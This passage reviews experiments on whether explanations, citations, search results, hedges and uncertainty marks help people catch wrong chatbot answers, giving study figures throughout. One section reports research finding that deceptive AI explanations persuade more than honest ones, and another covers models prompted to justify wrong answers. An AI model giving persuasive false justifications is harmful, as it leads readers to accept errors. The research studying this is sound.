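Readers given explanations would make the fewest mistakes overall, about 8, compared with 11 for readers given the full document and 16 for those given passages. But readers given explanations would accept six of the ten wrong answers. Those given passages would accept only two, but would also doubt about 14 right answers. Rejecting a right answer does little harm if the reader can look up the figure again, so passages would suit a doctor or reviewer for whom the main danger is accepting a false figure.

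The explanations seem to have increased participants' willingness to accept any answer more than they reduced their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A standard measure called d′ separates these two effects by converting the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers into positions on a bell curve and taking the distance between them. From the estimates above, d′ is about 2.0 with the full document, 1.9 with passages and 1.8 with explanations. These values are rough because they come from group averages and because the explanation group accepted nearly every right answer.

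### Why the rates may not carry over

The explanations in this experiment were closer to arguments for the answers than to checks on them. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether the answer was right or wrong. For some wrong answers, the model instead explained why they were incorrect, and the researchers kept those explanations. Participants had read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, so they had good reason to treat a one-sided argument as an independent check. A model instructed to look for errors might have helped them more.

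The explanations also raised participants' trust in the AI that had produced the answers, to 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the group given the full article and 4.3 in the group given passages. Participants trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages.

Some of the wrong answers were easier to spot than a wrong risk ratio would be. One placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada, an error a reader would notice by glancing at the article.

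The researchers excluded articles for which participants seemed not to have used the aid, and replaced participants who repeatedly seemed not to use it. The rates therefore describe people who looked at the evidence. In ordinary use many people don't look, and they may look even less often when only one answer in ten is wrong, but professional data curators might be more careful than participants with no stake in the result.

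The differences between the aids also depended on the type of answer. For the study's location and technology, accuracy did not differ significantly between the aids. For the threats, main finding and recommendations, which required participants to combine information, the explanation group was significantly less accurate than the full-document group. The passage group's average was also lower than the full-document group's, but not significantly. This exploratory comparison suggests that a passage may be enough to check a single ratio, but that the whole paper is safer for checking whether a trial supports a broad conclusion.

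### Persuasive explanations

The CSIRO experiment had no group without an aid, so it can't show whether explanations are better than nothing. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) included such a group in an older experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. People had written the claims to be hard to verify. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, which was given ten passages from Wikipedia and reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

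| What participants saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| The ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| The explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Participants reached almost the same overall accuracy with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and took 1.0 minutes per claim instead of 2.5. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than participants who had seen only the claim. Participants given both the explanation and the passages took 2.7 minutes per claim and were not significantly more accurate than those given the passages alone.

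On these figures, people judge more answers correctly with explanations than with passages when the model is right more than about 70% of the time. Current models can easily reach that level, so explanations look better if only overall accuracy is measured. But the errors that remain are wrong answers supported by the model's explanations. The exact threshold is uncertain because each group had only 16 people.

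False explanations can even be more persuasive than honest ones. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated the truth of news headlines or trivia, saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their ratings. False verdicts changed beliefs more when they came with an explanation, and these explanations were more persuasive than accurate ones. The researchers chose the explanations from several that GPT-3 wrote, so the experiment doesn't measure how persuasive ordinary mistakes are. At least one label is also doubtful, because the paper's example of a deceptive trivia explanation is that a plane's black box is bright orange, which is true.

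Participants gave less credence to explanations that did not logically support the verdict. This helps them resist bad arguments but offers little protection when the reasoning is valid and a number is false. For example, a chatbot might misreport a ratio as 0.61 and correctly explain that a ratio of 0.61 means a 39% lower risk.

### Arguments for both sides, and contradictions

Having the model argue for both answers can make explanations less one-sided. In Si and colleagues' experiment, this raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the original explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when it was right. On those figures, two-sided arguments improve overall accuracy only if the model is wrong more than 40% of the time. Two-sided arguments did not significantly outperform the passages in either case.

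A model can argue convincingly for a false claim. For example, GPT-3.5 argued both for and against the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. It repeated that he ranked third when arguing for the claim, and correctly said he ranked fifth when arguing against it. It cited Wikipedia both times. Similarly, a reader who sees one argument for a value of 0.61 and another for 0.71 still has to check the paper to know which is right.

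Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found a similar trade-off with GPT-4. They gave 192 people difficult questions on which the model was right 75% of the time. Reading arguments for both answers before talking to the model made participants more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Two-sided arguments may therefore be most useful for answers a reader already has reason to doubt.

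An explanation that contradicts itself can also help readers reject a wrong answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed 308 people prepared answers to eight yes-or-no questions. Half of the answers were wrong. One wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and the researchers had not planted these contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

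The same kind of check works for a trial. If an answer gives a risk ratio of 0.61 and reports heart attacks in 15% of treated patients and 21% of controls, a reader can divide 15 by 21, get 0.71, and see that the figures don't match. An explanation that includes the underlying counts is more useful for this check than one that describes how the drug works. But if the model produces false counts that match the wrong ratio, the calculation will seem to confirm it.

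Asking the model to explain itself again seems to help little. Kim and colleagues first ran a smaller study in which 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then answered them again using prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". In 44 of 47 cases they gave the same answer as before. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment and found that people were less likely to answer factual questions correctly when they exchanged more than one message with the model. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but there was no sign that questioning the model further exposed its mistakes.

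In *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of answers based on retrieved documents, participants' trust did not always match the quality of the answer. Some participants ignored the explanations because they felt they already knew the topic.

### Citations

Kim and colleagues' main experiment also varied whether answers came with three links to sources, an explanation, both or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
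|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants without any aid agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. Even with sources, participants answered only about 53% of the questions correctly, compared with 45% for those without any aid and 50% for guessing.

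Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and participants clicked on at least one in 26% of the cases where they could. When the model's answer was wrong, those who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. The people who clicked may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with. Even after clicking, they agreed with the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the sources were relevant and generally accurate.

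Links to sources also made participants feel they needed less information. When a correct answer had no explanation, adding links raised participants' average confidence from 4.55 to 5.50 out of 7 and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71% to 34%.

A citation can increase trust even when it has nothing to do with the answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, and others saw citations to random pages that the system had found for other people's questions.

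People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones but, according to the researchers, still more than answers with none. That last difference disappeared when participants checked the random citations. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, and the difference was not significant.

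Participants checked citations for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). Checking meant holding the mouse over the citation number to see the web address, so participants read the sources even less often than this. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, but they may have checked because they already doubted it. The study also did not separate right answers from wrong ones, so it shows that citations raise trust but not whether they help people reject errors.

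Other studies have also found little checking. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but clicked on only about 12% of them. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. About 95% reported checking answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people reported always doing so. People may overstate how often they check, and "some of the time" could mean very rarely.

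Warren and colleagues also showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The wrong medical answer gave the starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug, as 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Across all topics, participants rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. Adding source icons made no significant difference to these ratings. Participants couldn't open the sources from a screenshot, so the experiment tested only the effect of seeing the icons.

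The same researchers interviewed eight chatbot users and found that they preferred quoted excerpts to bare links, because an excerpt shows which part of the source the answer relies on and takes less effort to check. This fits the CSIRO result for passages, where participants could reach the evidence in one click without searching a whole article.

### Search results

Search results can help when they show the reader a correct answer. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of nine answers to general questions. A third of the answers were right, a third slightly wrong and a third badly wrong. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results, and the third had to run a search for each question and upload a screenshot of it.

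| Answer | No search results | Fixed results | Reader's own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Slightly wrong | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Badly wrong | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

*Average accuracy rating, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate)*

Fixed search results and results from the reader's own search both lowered the ratings of wrong answers without lowering those of right ones, which helped readers tell them apart. The gap in ratings between right and slightly wrong answers grew from 0.32 points to 0.62 with fixed results and 0.74 with the reader's own search. Only people who searched for themselves rated right answers more highly. The two kinds of results were equally relevant and likely to contain a correct answer, so the difference probably comes from how people treat evidence they have found themselves.

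Even with search results, participants rated slightly wrong answers above the midpoint of the scale. A mostly accurate trial summary with one wrong ratio is more like these answers than the badly wrong ones. The test also favoured searching, because about 91% of the search results contained a correct answer, whereas search results are less likely to show a trial's exact confidence interval.

Companies may have little incentive to add search results, because participants rated the model itself lower when they had them. Ratings were 3.55 out of 5 without results, 3.34 with fixed results and 3.33 when participants ran their own searches. The researchers suggest that the results exposed the model's mistakes and took effort to read.

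Searching can also strengthen belief in a wrong answer. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people read long answers from GPT-4 and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones, after they had the chance to research them online. One possible reason is that a long answer contains many true statements, and a reader who confirms several may come to trust the rest.

Readers who check an answer may also end up back at the page the chatbot used. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use the Copilot assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy without making participants feel they needed to check them. When participants did check facts, they often turned to the same sources as Copilot. Checking this way may appear to confirm an outdated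 figure, such as an interim hazard ratio.

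## Uncertainty marks, warnings and later use of the tool

Links and passages help readers who have decided to check an answer, but they don't show which figures most need checking. Uncertainty marks can show this with a colour behind a word, a percentage beside an answer or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". A disclaimer such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is cruder because it appears on right and wrong answers alike.

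### From a score to a mark

Every mark that varies with the model's uncertainty is based on a score. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three common kinds of score in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*.

| Level | Where the score comes from | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Word | The probability the model gave each token as it wrote | Red shading, darker for more uncertainty |
| Relation between claims | The model splits its answer into a main claim and arguments for or against it, and scores each one | A diagram of linked boxes with percentages |
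| Whole answer | The model states how uncertain it is | A red bar |

A word can consist of several tokens, so the software averages the logarithms of their probabilities:

word uncertainty = 1 − e^(average log probability)

Suppose a chatbot gives the false ratio of 0.61 for the first invented trial. It assigns a probability of 99% to "0" and 30% to "61", and the software ignores the decimal point. The average log probability is about −0.61, so the uncertainty is 46%. The wrong digits alone have an uncertainty of 70%, but averaging them with the easy "0" lowers the figure.

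Word scores also combine uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about phrasing. If a model is equally likely to write "lowered" or "reduced", whichever word it produces gets an uncertainty of at least 50%, although the meaning is the same. An outdated figure that appeared often in the training text can have a high probability and therefore no shading.

An uncertainty mark misleads readers when the score behind it is wrong. *HoT* (2025) describes a method in which a model highlights the facts its answer relies on. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated the highlighted passages in 120 right answers and 120 wrong ones. It gave high confidence to 79.2% of the passages in right answers and 73.0% of those in wrong answers. It gave low confidence to 6.0% and 13.8%, respectively. Some of the high ratings in wrong answers may be justified, because a wrong answer can contain true statements.

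If those rates applied to 100 figures about trials, 10 of them wrong, about seven of the 100 would get a low-confidence mark. A marked figure would be twice as likely to be wrong as an average one (20% against 10%). But a reader who checked only the marked figures would find 1.4 errors on average, while one who checked 20 figures at random would find two. Marks can therefore make each check more likely to find an error, yet leave more errors uncorrected if readers stop checking unmarked figures.

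### Does more detail help?

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether the level of detail changes what readers do. They recruited 192 people in the United States, mostly graduates and none in medical jobs, and split them into four groups of 48. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links in the answers or search Google in a panel beside them.

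| Result | No marks | Word | Relation | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67.4% | 73.0%* | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Clicked a link | 55.7% | no clear change | 31.8%* | no clear change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | no clear change | 24.7%* | no clear change |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96* | 4.09* |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |

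*\* Significantly different from the group with no marks*

Uncertainty marks on words made participants agree with the model more often. Marks on the relations between claims reduced clicking and searching without raising agreement. Relation marks and whole-answer marks lowered participants' confidence in their own answers. No kind of mark significantly changed how many questions they got right.

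The direction of the fall in clicking is more reliable than its size. A further analysis in the paper gives the relation group a click rate of only 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, which does not fit an overall rate of 31.8%. The marks differed in format (a diagram, a bar and a set of coloured words) as well as in detail. Villavicencio and colleagues chose a format to suit each kind of score, so the experiment can't show whether the detail or the format caused the differences.

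### Why more information can mean fewer checks

Participants may have treated inspecting the relation diagram as a way of verifying the answer. One participant skipped the links because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". In the relation group, 12 people who did not verify answers gave similar reasons or wrote that they trusted the AI, compared with five in the whole-answer group and four in the word group. However, the diagram's scores came from the same model as the answer, so if the model had learned a wrong hazard ratio, it could give a high score to the claim that contained it.

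The relation group was also less sure of its answers but consulted sources outside the tool less often. Apparently, a display can make people doubt an answer without making them check it. Blanchard and colleagues draw the same distinction between scepticism and verification.

Readers may also misunderstand what a score means. Warren and colleagues showed their eight interviewees designs with labels and percentages. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, others the share of the answer that was accurate, and others the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

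With word marks, most of the text stays unshaded, and readers may take the lack of shading as approval. This could explain the higher agreement, although the experiment did not test it. Some participants used the shading to decide where to look, while others called it "visual noise".

### Wrong answers avoided and right answers lost

Two older experiments tested simpler signals. *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), by several of the researchers who later tested links and explanations, used the same kind of medical questions with 404 people. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023, and half were wrong. In one group, some answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like" instead of a plain yes or no. In another, the phrase was impersonal, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

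First-person hedges lowered participants' agreement with the model from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised their accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Half the model's answers were wrong. Using that rate in the same calculation as for the CSIRO experiment suggests that participants accepted about 52% of wrong answers, down from about 67%, and still accepted about 95% of right ones, or slightly more. These are rough estimates, because the published averages come from a statistical model. The paper's exploratory analysis also attributes the gain in accuracy to fewer accepted wrong answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. Participants without AI answered 74.2% correctly, so the first-person hedges undid most of the loss in accuracy from using the tool.

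Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to solve logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Another group saw red highlights on words to which the model had given a low probability. A third group's advice implied an answer without stating it.

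The table compares acceptance with and without each aid. For Bo and colleagues, it covers only logic questions where the participant's first answer differed from the model's.

| Aid | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Word marks (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 83% → 89% | 52% → 57% |
| Relation marks | 83% → 82% | 52% → 52% |
| Whole-answer marks | 83% → 77% | 52% → 55% |
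| "I'm not sure, but" (*I'm Not Sure, But*, estimated) | 95% → 98% | 67% → 52% |
| "It's unclear, but" (estimated) | 95% → 96% | 67% → 60% |
| Disclaimer (Bo and colleagues) | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% |
| Red highlights | 66% → 52% | 56% → 38% |
| Implied answer | 66% → 58% | 56% → 37% |

The studies had different starting levels because their tasks and participants differed, so only the changes within each study are comparable. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, the marks did not significantly change how well people separated right answers from wrong ones. In a second set of figures in the paper, people accepted 47% of wrong answers without marks, which would make the rise with word marks larger.

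Red highlights and implied answers clearly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. They also seemed to reduce acceptance of right advice, although those reductions were not significant. The trade-off looks worse when most answers are right. If 10 of 100 answers were wrong, the rates for red highlights imply that a reader would accept about two fewer wrong answers and about 13 fewer right ones. In ordinary use, the reader could look up the answers they didn't accept, but participants in this experiment couldn't.

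Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between accepting right and wrong advice, and only on the logic questions. No aid improved it on the bean task. The implied answer made participants less likely to move towards bad advice (57% instead of 85%), but also less likely to move towards good advice (67% instead of 91%). Bo and colleagues deliberately left out questions that people can answer only if they know the fact. People can reconsider a logic puzzle after reading a reminder, but they can't work out whether a trial's ratio was 0.61 or 0.71 by thinking harder.

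Other studies offer weaker evidence on disclaimers. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, measures focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false statements. More specific warnings appear more promising. In a study across three kinds of task, people found more errors when told where the system tended to fail. For trial results, users might be warned that a model often confuses interim and final analyses.

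The wording of a hedge also affects how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this for a model's trivia answers, introduced by different phrases. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Even similar phrases had very different results, with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. But a developer who turns a score of 80% into words could change how many people accept the answer by the choice of phrase.

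### Hiding doubtful text

A tool can also remove doubtful statements instead of marking them. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 employees of one company AI-written biographies of little-known people. 43% of the facts in the biographies were wrong. Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open the Wikipedia article to check.

| Treatment of the text | Correct judgements | Opened the article | Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1 to 5) |
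|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| False parts highlighted | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| True parts highlighted | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| False parts removed | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| False parts made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

People had checked the facts, so the highlights were more accurate than a model's own scores would be. Even so, participants who saw the false parts highlighted made the fewest correct judgements, significantly fewer than those who saw them removed or made vague. They also opened the article least often, although that difference could be due to chance. Participants who saw vague wording accepted significantly fewer wrong statements than those who saw highlights. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected right statements. Neither removing the false parts nor making them vague was significantly better than leaving the text unchanged, except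 in how trustworthy and correct the AI seemed.

The test also favours hiding, because participants never read the false statements in those versions. If the scores came from a model, the tool would remove some true statements and leave some false ones, and the higher trust would extend to the remaining errors. For the invented trial, the tool might replace "the risk ratio was 0.61" with "the drug was linked to fewer heart attacks". That is true, but a reader who asked for the size of the effect would have to find it elsewhere.

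Readers may still like visible marks. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), participants preferred answers with every phrase coloured by its score and rated the accuracy of those answers as easier to check. These ratings don't show that people checked more or made fewer mistakes.

### Ranking what to check

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool meant to help readers with limited time check the passages most likely to be wrong. The tool uses signals the model produced while writing a long answer to estimate the probability that the evidence supports each passage. It lists the passages least likely to be supported first, explains what might be wrong with each one, and suggests how to check it.

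Eighteen regular users of language models each reviewed two long answers on general topics and could make up to five checks per answer. With U-Lens they wasted an average of 0.13 checks on passages that contained no error, compared with 1.75 when each sentence had only a label of low, medium or high support. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their judgements of the passages they checked were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but that difference was not significant.

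The experiment did not measure how many right and wrong statements participants accepted across the whole answer, and no group read answers without marks. The researchers also excluded answers that were nearly free of errors, where a tool would probably send readers to more passages that were correct. The main danger is an error that the tool misses. One participant said of unmarked errors, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Others worried that they had read the rest carelessly, and one spent extra time looking for problems the tool had missed.

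### After the session

There is little evidence on how people use the tool later. All the experiments on marks and warnings described above measured behaviour within a single session, and most of their findings about later use concern intentions or trust.

People might use a tool less after they discover an error. Warren and colleagues' interviewees expected to forgive a wrong answer marked as low confidence, but not one marked as high confidence. One predicted, "I would probably not use AI again". But they were reacting to an imagined error, and people annoyed by a chatbot may still keep using it. In an experiment with 5,151 people, the same researchers found that confidence marks and source labels had small effects on how participants rated an answer, which disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. This suggests that a warning does little to protect a tool's reputation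 after an error is discovered, although the experiment measured ratings of a single answer and not later use.

Hedging may also discourage people from using a system again. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, participants who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system in future (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges), while impersonal hedges did not have this effect. A company that wants to keep its users therefore has a reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though they reduced the acceptance of wrong answers the most. Do and Geyer found no significant differences in willingness to use the system, and suggest that the session was too short to change it.

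Seeing an error flagged can increase trust. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) tested factuality scores that the researchers had written by hand. Trust fell among people who had believed the answer, but rose among those who had doubted it and then saw the scores flag its errors. The effect of that added trust on checking is unclear, since people who believe a tool flags its own mistakes may stop looking for others.

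Bad experiences may encourage checking. Several participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, including some who saw no marks, said they verified answers because chatbots had misled them before. The experiment measured clicks and searches directly, but the link to earlier errors comes from participants' own explanations. The search panel on the screen may also have reminded people to check.

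Checking takes time, which is a reason to expect old habits to return. In the U-Lens experiment, one check took an average of 2.7 minutes with the tool and 3.5 minutes with simple labels, counting from when the participant chose how to check. Verifying 20 figures in a report would therefore take 53 or 70 minutes. Better models also make checking less rewarding. A reader who checks figures at random with the tool would find an error about every 22 minutes if 12% of them were wrong, but would need more than two hours to find one if 2% were wrong. Each error may do as much harm as before, but the reader has fewer reminders that errors exist. This is an argument about incentives, and none of these experiments tested whether people check less as errors become rarer.

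Bo and colleagues caution that people could learn to ignore a constant disclaimer, as hospital staff do with frequent false alarms, and suggest showing one only when errors are especially likely. Their participants saw the disclaimer on just four questions, so its success on the logic puzzles doesn't show that it would still work after a month of use.

At work, checking also depends on whether anyone else cares about the errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that double-checking can use up the time a tool saves. It also describes a March 2026 paper which found that service workers did not check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. If that holds more widely, an employer who reviews a sample of figures might do more to keep people checking than a better-designed uncertainty mark would. The article does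 not report how often the workers skipped checks, or whether they checked more after an error was found.
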